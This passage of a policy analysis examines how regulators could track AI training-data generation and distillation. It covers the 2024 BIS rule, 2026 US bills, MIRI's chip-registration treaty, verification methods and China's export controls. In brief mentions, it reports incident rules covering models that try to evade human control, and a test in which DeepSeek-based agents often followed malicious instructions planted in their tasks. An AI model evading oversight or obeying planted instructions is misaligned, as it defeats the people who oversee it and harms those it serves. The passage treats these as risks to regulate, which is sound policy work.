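The business groups that commented on the proposal objected mainly to the paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, supported the aim but wanted reports once or twice a year, with safeguards.

An annual report would probably be enough for a list of clusters, since a cluster of 100,000 chips takes a long time to build and stays in use for years. Training plans change faster, so an annual report would often arrive after a training run had finished. On safeguards, BIS could point out that the Defense Production Act already keeps such reports confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

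Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the rule could burden open-source projects. This objection is weak at BIS's thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 training run costs around $100 million, which very few open-source projects could afford. BIS also described all the companies it expected the rule to cover as well-resourced.

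The objection is much stronger at the lower reporting threshold needed to cover generation. BIS expected its reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to file. At that rate, 500 owners would spend about 167,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 80 full-time employees. Much of the work would fall on universities and small companies that have no compliance staff.

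A government could reduce this burden by asking smaller owners for less information. If they only had to report the number and location of their chips and a contact person, the form might take ten hours a year, and 500 owners would spend 5,000 hours in total. But this form would show only which owners could generate a lot of text, not which ones did. For that, the government would need usage records, which take more work to prepare and reveal more about the owner's research.

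### What training thresholds miss

Omaar also objected that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models. Pistillo and Villalobos largely agree but want to keep the thresholds, which they call a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They discuss four techniques that let developers stay below the thresholds: distillation and similar ways of reusing models, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), adding new parameters to an existing model, and using more computing for each answer.

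In one example of distillation, a company trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that falls below the threshold. The company would escape its duties only if regulators failed to check for unreleased models. Another company could start with a teacher below the threshold and distil it into a student as capable as a larger model that would have exceeded the threshold.

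Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to regulate distilled models. The rules could cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or regulators could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The tenfold figure has weak support. It comes mostly from cases in which the student was much smaller than its teacher, such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But a smaller student is usually less capable too. In the charted comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, a 2.5-fold saving. Alibaba later reported a tenfold saving from on-policy distillation, but that was compared with a stage of reinforcement learning, not a whole training run.

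Neither fix would have covered R1's students. R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, far below the American threshold of 10^26. OpenThinker3-7B, whose teacher was the smaller QwQ-32B, took less than 10^24 FLOP, even counting the training of its Qwen base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached the threshold only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens, nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. That seems unlikely, so its students would probably be exempt too.

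If regulators applied the teacher rule with the EU's threshold of 10^25, it could cover too many people. K3.1 Pro would cross that threshold with 16 trillion tokens, and everyone who trained a student model on its answers would then fall under the rules, including a graduate student with one server. Pistillo and Villalobos answer the objection about burden with their counts of fewer than 20 and fewer than 40 organizations. This answer works for the lower threshold but not for the teacher rule, because the counts leave out people who train small students of large teachers. They acknowledge in a footnote that cheap techniques could greatly increase the number of developers, and mention that a team of six made Orca.

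The proposal would add the computing used for fine-tuning to the original training total only if it exceeds 15% of that total. It sets this threshold because smaller amounts rarely produce new general abilities and because regulators couldn't keep track of every modified model. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Training OpenThinker3-7B took about 0.4% of the computing used for its Qwen base model, so the rule would not count that training, even though it raised the model's score on AIME 2025 by 45 points.

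The paper also proposes counting the computing a model uses to answer a request if it is far above the normal amount. It estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per request can make up for about 100 times less training. Because this rule depends on the computing per request rather than the total, a teacher model that wrote a trillion tokens of ordinary answers would add nothing to the count. The paper's proposed changes therefore leave out the volume of generated training data, which the European Commission has since decided to count when the data is private.

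### The federal proposals of 2026

Three federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would require AI developers to report to the government or the public. Two of them reuse the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Proposal | Which models | Which developers | Generated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | Not in the public report on each model |
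| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Any size, with more duties for large developers | No report, but emergency orders can cover student models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Those the Commerce Department selects, by capability or other criteria | Anyone who develops a selected model | No report |

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from June by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model covering its languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but they wouldn't have to include its training data. The draft would also have a federal centre write voluntary guidelines on several security threats, including "model extraction", a term that often covers copying a closed model through its answers. Those guidelines might help companies such as Anthropic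 protect their models, but they wouldn't apply to someone running an open model at home.

In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as drawn from the longer draft. The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a risk plan and annual audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

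Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". But the lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a small organization that modified an open model already above 10^26 might fall under it. The bill counts the original training together with later changes, but is unclear about changes by a different developer.

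The FRONTIER Act would partly close the loophole for unreleased teacher models. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from that use. But the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold reduction for distilled models would require another act of Congress.

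The bill's section on emergency orders directly addresses distillation. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its development or use. By default, the order would also apply to any later model trained in substantial part on the first model's outputs. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. Wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

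This would be a strong power over student models, but the government might not know which models to use it on, because the bill doesn't require anyone to report what they generated or which teacher they used. An order would also bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If the model had open weights, a stranger who had already downloaded them could probably keep generating text, because working alone with a copy isn't obviously acting together with the developer.

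The bill would also bar states from making developers disclose information about a model's training if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. This ban would probably cover a state law that required reports on generated training data for safety reasons. A state law requiring all owners of large computing clusters to register might survive, because the bill allows general laws that don't target AI developers.

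The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is more flexible because it has no fixed threshold for computing or revenue. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and it could choose them by capability. A distilled model could then qualify even if its developer had used very little computing, including one that became dangerous when the developer fine-tuned somebody else's model.

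Developers would have seven days to report events such as the theft of weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, or the discovery that it could help people make biological weapons. Generating training data isn't on the list. The closest item covers a model that greatly speeds up AI research, but only when it does so "unprompted", and a teacher answering a developer's questions has been prompted. The Commerce Department could add events relating to serious harm, though it might struggle to justify including routine distillation. Under the bill as written, the government would learn about a dangerous student model only after its developer had noticed the danger.

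None of these proposals was close to becoming law by early autumn. In August, a Democratic House member was pushing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

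Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act would restore the duty on cluster owners, and the draft's table of contents has no section on it. An American company that bought 100,000 chips and used them only to run other people's open models would have less to report under these bills than under the 2024 proposal.

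## Treaty proposals that register and inspect AI chips

The US proposal of 2024 would have applied to clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would apply to any cluster of more than 16.

MIRI wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The full text of its proposed treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). People who think the danger is much smaller can still ask whether the treaty would show who is generating training data.

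### Which chips owners would have to register

The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that signed. A technical body would keep the register and coordinate inspections.

The draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s (1.58 × 10^16 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to run workloads together.

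Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities, and register the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would have continuous access to the facilities.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The chips would also need about two years to reach the draft's limit on training a new model. A lower number would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, but the treaty text gives governments 120 days for all of them.

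| Hardware | Computing power, in H100s | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 H100s (Open R1) | 512 | 41,000 GB | Yes |
| 16 GH200s (OpenThoughts' final dataset) | 16 | At least 1,536 GB | Yes, because of the memory |
| One server with eight H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | No |
| One server with eight B300s | 18 | Over 2,000 GB | Yes |
| SYNTHETIC-2's 736 data-centre chips | 736 | 83,000 GB | Probably |

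Hugging Face's cluster is 32 times the limit, and under the timetable, inspectors would be monitoring it by day 100. Because the cluster has fewer than 1,000 chips, Hugging Face would probably have to move them to a larger shared facility and use them remotely.

Whether a single server exceeds the limits depends on its generation of chip. Eight H200s fall below both limits but can run R1. At a third of the speed they reach in industry tests, they would generate as much text as the Open R1 run in about 17 days. Eight B300s, the smallest Nvidia server recommended for Kimi K3, are just over the limit. As chips improve, more single servers will exceed it.

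A pool of home machines is the least clear case. Gaming cards count as AI chips because the draft's definition includes all GPUs, though a single gaming PC would be exempt. Scher and colleagues set the 25-gigabit test above ordinary internet speeds so that regular people wouldn't break the rules. But the test for chips networked to run workloads together has no minimum speed, so it probably covers a pool like SYNTHETIC-2, where one company assigned the work and collected the results. If so, a pool of 24-gigabyte gaming cards would exceed the memory limit at 54 cards and could not legally stay in people's homes.

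### What a registered cluster could still do

The draft's main limits apply to training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Owners could continue to run existing models under inspection, since this isn't training. The draft has no separate rule for distillation or synthetic data. If Hugging Face repeated the Open R1 run on registered chips, the training limits wouldn't apply to generating the data. Training R1 took more than 10^24 FLOP, but its weights are already public, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using such weights.

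The draft treaty would cover synthetic data mainly when someone trained on enough of it. A developer planning to exceed 10^22 FLOP would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data. Training OpenThinker3-7B, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would need no approval. The same training with a 32-billion-parameter student would take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so inspectors could read every trace.

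On-policy distillation fits the draft's definition of training better, because the student generates text and the teacher scores it while the student's parameters are changing. But such runs can be far too small to require approval. Thinking Machines Lab's run used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, a sixtieth of the threshold.

A separate ban on some AI research might matter more. It covers new training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. The OpenThoughts team's thousand experiments on what makes a good dataset could easily fall under the ban. Under the treaty, people could probably keep using existing recipes, but a team looking for better ones might be breaking the law.

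Scher and colleagues focused on training because controlling inference (the running of finished models) would take more invasive measures. They said it was unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. They also judged that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They made that judgment in August 2025, and open models have become much stronger since.

### Telling training data from ordinary use

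Inspectors under the draft treaty would mainly need to tell training from inference. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which let them run a model but make it impractical to train a large one. A cluster connected this way could still generate traces for training a student model, just as it could run a chatbot. To count capability-relevant generation, a regulator would need to know what the text was for.

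*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, reviews the methods that could help:

| Method | What inspectors could learn about a generation run | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared workloads | The model, the prompts and the text | Simple as paperwork, but private checking needs secure hardware |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared model wrote the text | Partly tested |
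| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Research stage |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether that traffic fits the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Records signed by the chip | Which model wrote which text | A limited version exists, but current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the staff intended to do with the text | Usable now, with uncertain results |

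The owner would start by declaring the model, code, prompts and outputs. For Open R1, the declaration would list 400,000 mathematics problems, most of them answered twice, which doesn't look like normal chatbot use. Other cases would be harder to identify, because someone may decide to train on ordinary conversations months after they took place.

The paper suggests tracing a student model's training data back to its source. When developers declare a training run, they could show where the data came from and, for synthetic data, provide the program that generated it. Inspectors could then link the run to the earlier generation of that data. This is probably the most promising way to trace generation, but it only works if the student's training run is large enough to need declaring.

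To check that a declaration is true, inspectors would choose some of the prompts at random and run the model again on chips they trust. The sample can be small. If 1% of the declared answers were false, the chance of missing all of them would be:

0.99^(number of answers checked)

With 300 answers, that is about 5%. For Open R1, 300 answers out of 800,000 would take 12 GPU-hours at Hugging Face's faster speed.

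Randomness and rounding can make an honest rerun give a slightly different answer. In some models that use only part of their parameters for each token, the other questions in the same batch can also affect the answer. The paper lists six such problems and a fairly simple fix for each, such as recording the random numbers and rerunning whole batches.

The best public trial of a similar idea was Prime Intellect's fingerprint check in SYNTHETIC-2. The trial is encouraging, but a government trying to hide its activity would be harder to check than a volunteer with a gaming card. No public test in 2026 seems to have tried the full set of methods on a working data centre.

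Reruns can't detect work that the owner never declared. To find such work, inspectors could measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared work. But chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job, so inspectors would need to know how efficiently an honest owner would have done the same job. The paper lists this as an unsolved research problem.

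Records signed by the chips themselves would be the most exact. Each chip would certify which model produced which output from which input. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are strong enough, and they expect ideal ones to take another two to five years to develop. They also note that replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

The RAND paper and the draft treaty also differ in scale. The paper deals with thousands of chips running for months, while the treaty starts above 16. According to the paper, only signed records and traffic recorders might work for smaller jobs, because sensors are too imprecise and too few people are involved for whistleblowers to be reliable. So the methods most likely to work on a run the size of Open R1 are among the least ready.

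*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is fairly hopeful. It examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds workable ways to verify them. It adds that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns later. The report is only partly independent support, since its co-authors include Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the RAND paper, and Scher.

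CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on verifying how developers train AI systems, what the systems can do, and whether safety tests were done properly. Its examples do not include measuring how much text the systems generate.

### Why count chips?

Chips are much easier to count than data. At about four bytes per token, all of Open R1's traces would take up roughly 20 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick, while the 512 chips that generated them need a machine room and several hundred kilowatts of power.

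Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips use. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new AI chips before anyone bought them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, but a treaty China signed could cover its factories too.

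Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, whatever their share of the total, and so reject the view that old chips matter little because new ones will soon far outnumber them. Their argument is particularly strong for generating training data, since a few hundred old H100s are enough to produce a large dataset. They propose finding old chips through sales records, interviews and inspections, and paying owners to hand them in.

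Chips could also report their own location. Scher and colleagues suggest adding this feature through software updates, but they don't rely on it because owners could refuse the updates.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they go abroad. As introduced, the bill targets smuggling and wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. It could help keep a register of chips accurate, but a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is generating.

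### Home computers, secrets and political will

Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor consumer computers. They doubt it is possible and consider it morally undesirable. But the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. To keep up, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one of their main arguments for banning some research, since slower progress would keep home computers from becoming dangerous. The argument is consistent, but the ban would do nothing about small open-weight teacher models that already run on a gaming PC.

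Companies and governments would also worry about exposing secrets. A full declaration could contain a company's model weights and its customers' medical questions, and few governments would want foreign inspectors near a military data centre. The usual solution is to run the checks on sealed computers that both sides have examined and that release only a short result, such as pass or fail. The draft would also allow different methods at sensitive sites. Both approaches are reasonable, but much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against serious attackers.

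The costs would fall unevenly. Storing users' prompts for inspectors would add around 0.01% to the cost of running the model, according to the RAND paper. Sensors would cost more, because precise monitoring might require one for every chip. A university with 20 H100s might have to send them to another site. Scher and colleagues point out that many people already rent chips remotely, and suggest subsidizing electricity for those who cooperate, which would lower their bills but not address the loss of privacy.

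The political obstacles are the largest. Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. Some critics add that countries outside the treaty would continue developing AI. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. The draft treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities used in attempts to build superintelligence. A government that only wanted to know about training data would have little reason to accept this provision.

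Scher and colleagues outline a sequence in which the United States and China begin with voluntary declarations and later exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of their data centres. A government might accept this as a smaller first step because it wouldn't have to agree to halt anything. The lists wouldn't include how much text the systems generate, so the governments would have to add that.

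## Controls on releasing open weights in China and the United States

The owner of a registered cluster can still run any model whose weights are public. A government could act earlier by deciding whether developers may publish the weights. China has the most power to do this because its companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on advanced AI models, but new open releases would get automatic licences under the draft.

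### What the Chinese ministries announced

Chinese officials began private talks on such controls in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. By July the commerce ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies, as TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported.

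The ministries announced their plan on 16 October, and early accounts of it conflicted. Chan (2026) described a draft in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Fortune's headline for the story, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), made the controls sound final. 荣 (2026) called the plan an "AI ban" in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, but also explained how much it does not restrict.

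In an official notice, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry propose to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. They took comments until 15 November. The notice also contains a rule that is already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other lists "restricted" technologies that exporters need permission to export. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive information. It would restrict exports of models of any size trained on less sensitive "important data".

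荣 reports that, among other large models, the draft would restrict any that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world.

The controls are much looser for open releases. The notice does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for new releases, with approval almost as soon as the developer files. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same reading.

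The table applies the draft to some existing models, assuming none of them learned from core or important data:

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Outside the controls, because its weights are public |
| Open version of Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Outside the controls, for the same reason |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking, according to 荣 | Outside the controls, for the same reason |
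| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Restricted, because it is closed |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | Probably none | Outside the controls |

The size test is easy to check because anyone can count a published model's parameters, but the ranking test is harder because its result depends on who does the ranking.

None of the three tests measures how well a model teaches, and some good teachers, such as QwQ-32B, are small. A Chinese developer could also train a small student model on a restricted model's answers and freely export the student model, as long as that model met none of the tests.

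### What developers must register now

The registration rule covers transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, selling control of it to a foreign owner, and anything else the commerce ministry specifies. It plausibly covers open release too, though it doesn't name it, because an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the rule applies.

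The AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax filed registration paperwork and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the notice, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported this as a clearance, which may overstate it, since the interim rule calls for a filing and describes no approval step.

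The form has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. These make sense for a private sale, but an open release is free to anyone, anywhere, so officials would learn little from the form that they couldn't read on the model's download page.

The Chinese government would learn more from a private licence. If a foreign bank licensed the unpublished weights of ERNIE 5.0 and ran the model on its own servers, no hosting provider would be involved, but the government would learn the bank's name and stated purpose from the form. The form still wouldn't show how much text the bank generated, or whether the bank later used that text for training. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American proposal of 2024 would have produced a list of such self-hosting customers.

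The draft doesn't cover foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app or a paid service in China. A company abroad could buy millions of reasoning traces from such a model without anyone registering an export. But the developer would have a billing record, so a duty on hosting providers could cover this route.

### Why an American rule exempted published weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control exports of model weights. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one.

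American export law generally doesn't apply to technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, and controlling a file that the recipient can download from a public website would achieve very little. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. Exempting open weights made little practical difference, because the largest well-known open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the threshold for control.

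The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to comply. The rule would have had little effect on R1 or K3 because their developers published them from China.

The United States has required notice of open releases before. For years, people who published encryption source code online had to email its web address to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. The department dropped this requirement for standard encryption in 2021. Officials learned from the emails where the code was but not who used it, and a similar notice for model weights would have the same limit.

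### The American debate after Kimi K3

When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, the American debate turned to limiting the use of Chinese models. Ideas included making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting more Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans can't supply without a licence. An industry letter opposed broad restrictions.

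In June the administration had already postponed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. No general ban on downloading or running Chinese open weights seems to be in force in early December 2026.

Adding a company to the Entity List restricts what Americans can send it, such as chips and software. It doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading what the company has published. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and GLM-5.3. A listing can make it harder for a company to train its next model, but it is a slow and uncertain way to reduce the supply of open-weight teacher models.

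Liability for hosting would have a quicker effect. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 to cloud customers within about ten days of its release, and they would probably drop such models if hosting them could lead to lawsuits or fines. In 2024, the Commerce Department similarly banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, but it didn't penalize people who kept using copies they already had.

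A ban on downloading weights would be the strictest control. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, with penalties that could include prison. Its literal wording could cover a student who downloads R1. It would also be very hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot tell whether the owner of a private machine downloaded a copy before or after the ban.

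### The arguments for and against open release

Supporters of restrictions stress that release is irreversible. A company can ban a customer or fix a safeguard in a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. China's commerce ministry worries about "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtaining AI that attacks critical systems, and says AI must remain under human control. In the United States, the concern is more often that open release spreads Chinese technology and helps China's military and industry.

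People who would restrict only hosting mostly worry about the reliability of Chinese models in American businesses, and they have some evidence. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But a company that runs the model itself has the same weakness and less help from a host that could filter the instructions. American hosting helps address the concern that private data will end up in China.

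Defenders of open weights cite research, competition and sovereignty. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings only if they have the weights. 玉渊谭天 adds that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips while testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open release lets many more institutions check the work of the big developers. This argument supports open release as a way to find dangers more than as a way to contain them, because a tester who finds a serious flaw can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

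One argument for open models is that they help competition, because start-ups can build on them without paying a rival or waiting for its permission. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), warning that cutting off access to China's open models could hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world even more than China's own AI industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also supported open models, partly because it wanted the world to build on American ones.

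A country that relies on another country's hosted models can suddenly lose access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, as 深圳市商务发展促进中心 reports. A foreign government or company running open weights on its own machines doesn't face that risk. It would also be wary of any scheme that reported its use of those weights to the US or Chinese government.

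Beijing has reasons to let open-weight releases continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that they bring Chinese companies attention, investors and talent, put Chinese technology into workflows abroad, and challenge the high prices of American firms. Chinese developers are also short of chips, so it is hard for them to serve many users while training the next model. Open release shifts much of the serving to other people's hardware, which helps the developers but makes it harder to measure how much their models generate.

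Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, since it already monitors online life in China closely. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests seems a more likely reason. Writing two months before the notice, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The draft fits that view well, because it creates a legal way to stop open releases but approves them automatically for now. Thorbecke reads the draft in much the same way.

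### How release controls would affect generation

If China stopped open releases in January 2027 and nobody else released comparable models, the lag between open and closed models would grow from 4–10 months to 16–22 months by January 2028, not counting any improvements people made to existing open models. Self-hosted teachers would then become much less important over time to a regulator concerned mainly with the most advanced AI.

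Controls on releasing weights would not affect existing copies. K3.1 Pro fits on a single hard drive, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it could keep generating mathematics solutions or working exploits for years. This gap matters most under a treaty that freezes AI progress, because old teacher models would not fall behind newer ones.

Stopping releases would also move some generation back to hosting providers. A developer who wanted text from a new Chinese model would have to buy it from the company that made it, and that company could count the tokens. Release controls and provider-based reporting would therefore work fairly well together, although the company would report to the Chinese government, and the US government would see the information only if the two agreed to exchange it. Chan reports progress on a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of dangerous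 AI incidents, a much narrower exchange.

If the United States restricted only the hosting of Chinese models, American hosts would stop serving them. Customers would have to choose another model, use a host abroad, or run the weights themselves, which many companies could now afford to do. An American regulator would then lose records that a reporting duty could have provided, even though total generation might hardly fall.

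The law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined hosting. If it covered only companies that sell access by the token, a customer could rent bare machines and load K3 onto them. Extending it to rented machines would force cloud companies to find out which models their customers run, which they currently avoid doing. A regulator who wants to monitor AI generation would do better to let hosts keep serving open models and require them to report it.

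### Could a licence make users report?

A developer could release weights on the condition that users report large generation runs. China could require such a clause in return for an automatic licence. An advantage of this approach is that it would reach self-hosters directly, in any country, without requiring chips to be registered.

The reporting clause has a precedent. In 1999 Apple published some of its operating system under a licence that required people to notify the company if they used modified versions for anything other than research or personal use. The Free Software Foundation objected to giving one company this central control, and Apple later dropped the requirement. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, tests licences by imagining a castaway with a computer on a desert island. If the castaway can't comply without sending a message, Debian doesn't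 consider the software free. A model with a reporting clause would fail this test, and many users would refuse to call it open.

Meta has tried a milder kind of disclosure. Since Llama 3.1, it has required anyone who distributes a model built on a Llama model, or trained on its output, to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. DeepSeek made two of its R1 students from Llama models and named them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, with "Llama" near the end rather than at the start. Meta doesn't seem to have taken any action, even though the breach was visible in the name of a famous model. A week of unreported generation would be harder to police because Meta would have no evidence of it.

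The developer would be poorly placed to enforce a reporting duty in its licence. DeepSeek encouraged people to distil R1 and would gain nothing by suing those who failed to report. A court might struggle to put a value on the missing report, and it is not settled whether copyright protects model weights. People who train on a published dataset of the teacher's outputs never have to accept the teacher's licence. DeepSeek also can't add a reporting duty to copies of R1 that people already have.

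Reporting to the developer would be difficult even if users were honest. R1 models were downloaded 9.1 million times in one month of 2025. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, but if one in a thousand led to a reportable run, the developer would have had to process about 9,000 reports. An American laboratory would also have to describe its training work to a Chinese company, and the American government would probably forbid that.

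A government could enforce the duty itself by requiring its residents by law to report. The licence would then add little except notice to users that the duty exists. The government would still have to find the runs that nobody reported.

Developers could at least record who downloads their weights. Hugging Face already lets them require contact details before a download, which would give a regulator a list of people to ask. But the list would miss anyone who got a leaked copy. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to copy.

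A reporting clause is much more practical when a developer licenses unpublished weights to a few customers. The developer knows who they are, can write audits into the contract, and can refuse them the next model if they break its terms. The Chinese registration form already has fields for the recipient and purpose of such deals, and two more could cover an estimate of how much text the customer will generate and whether it will train on that text.
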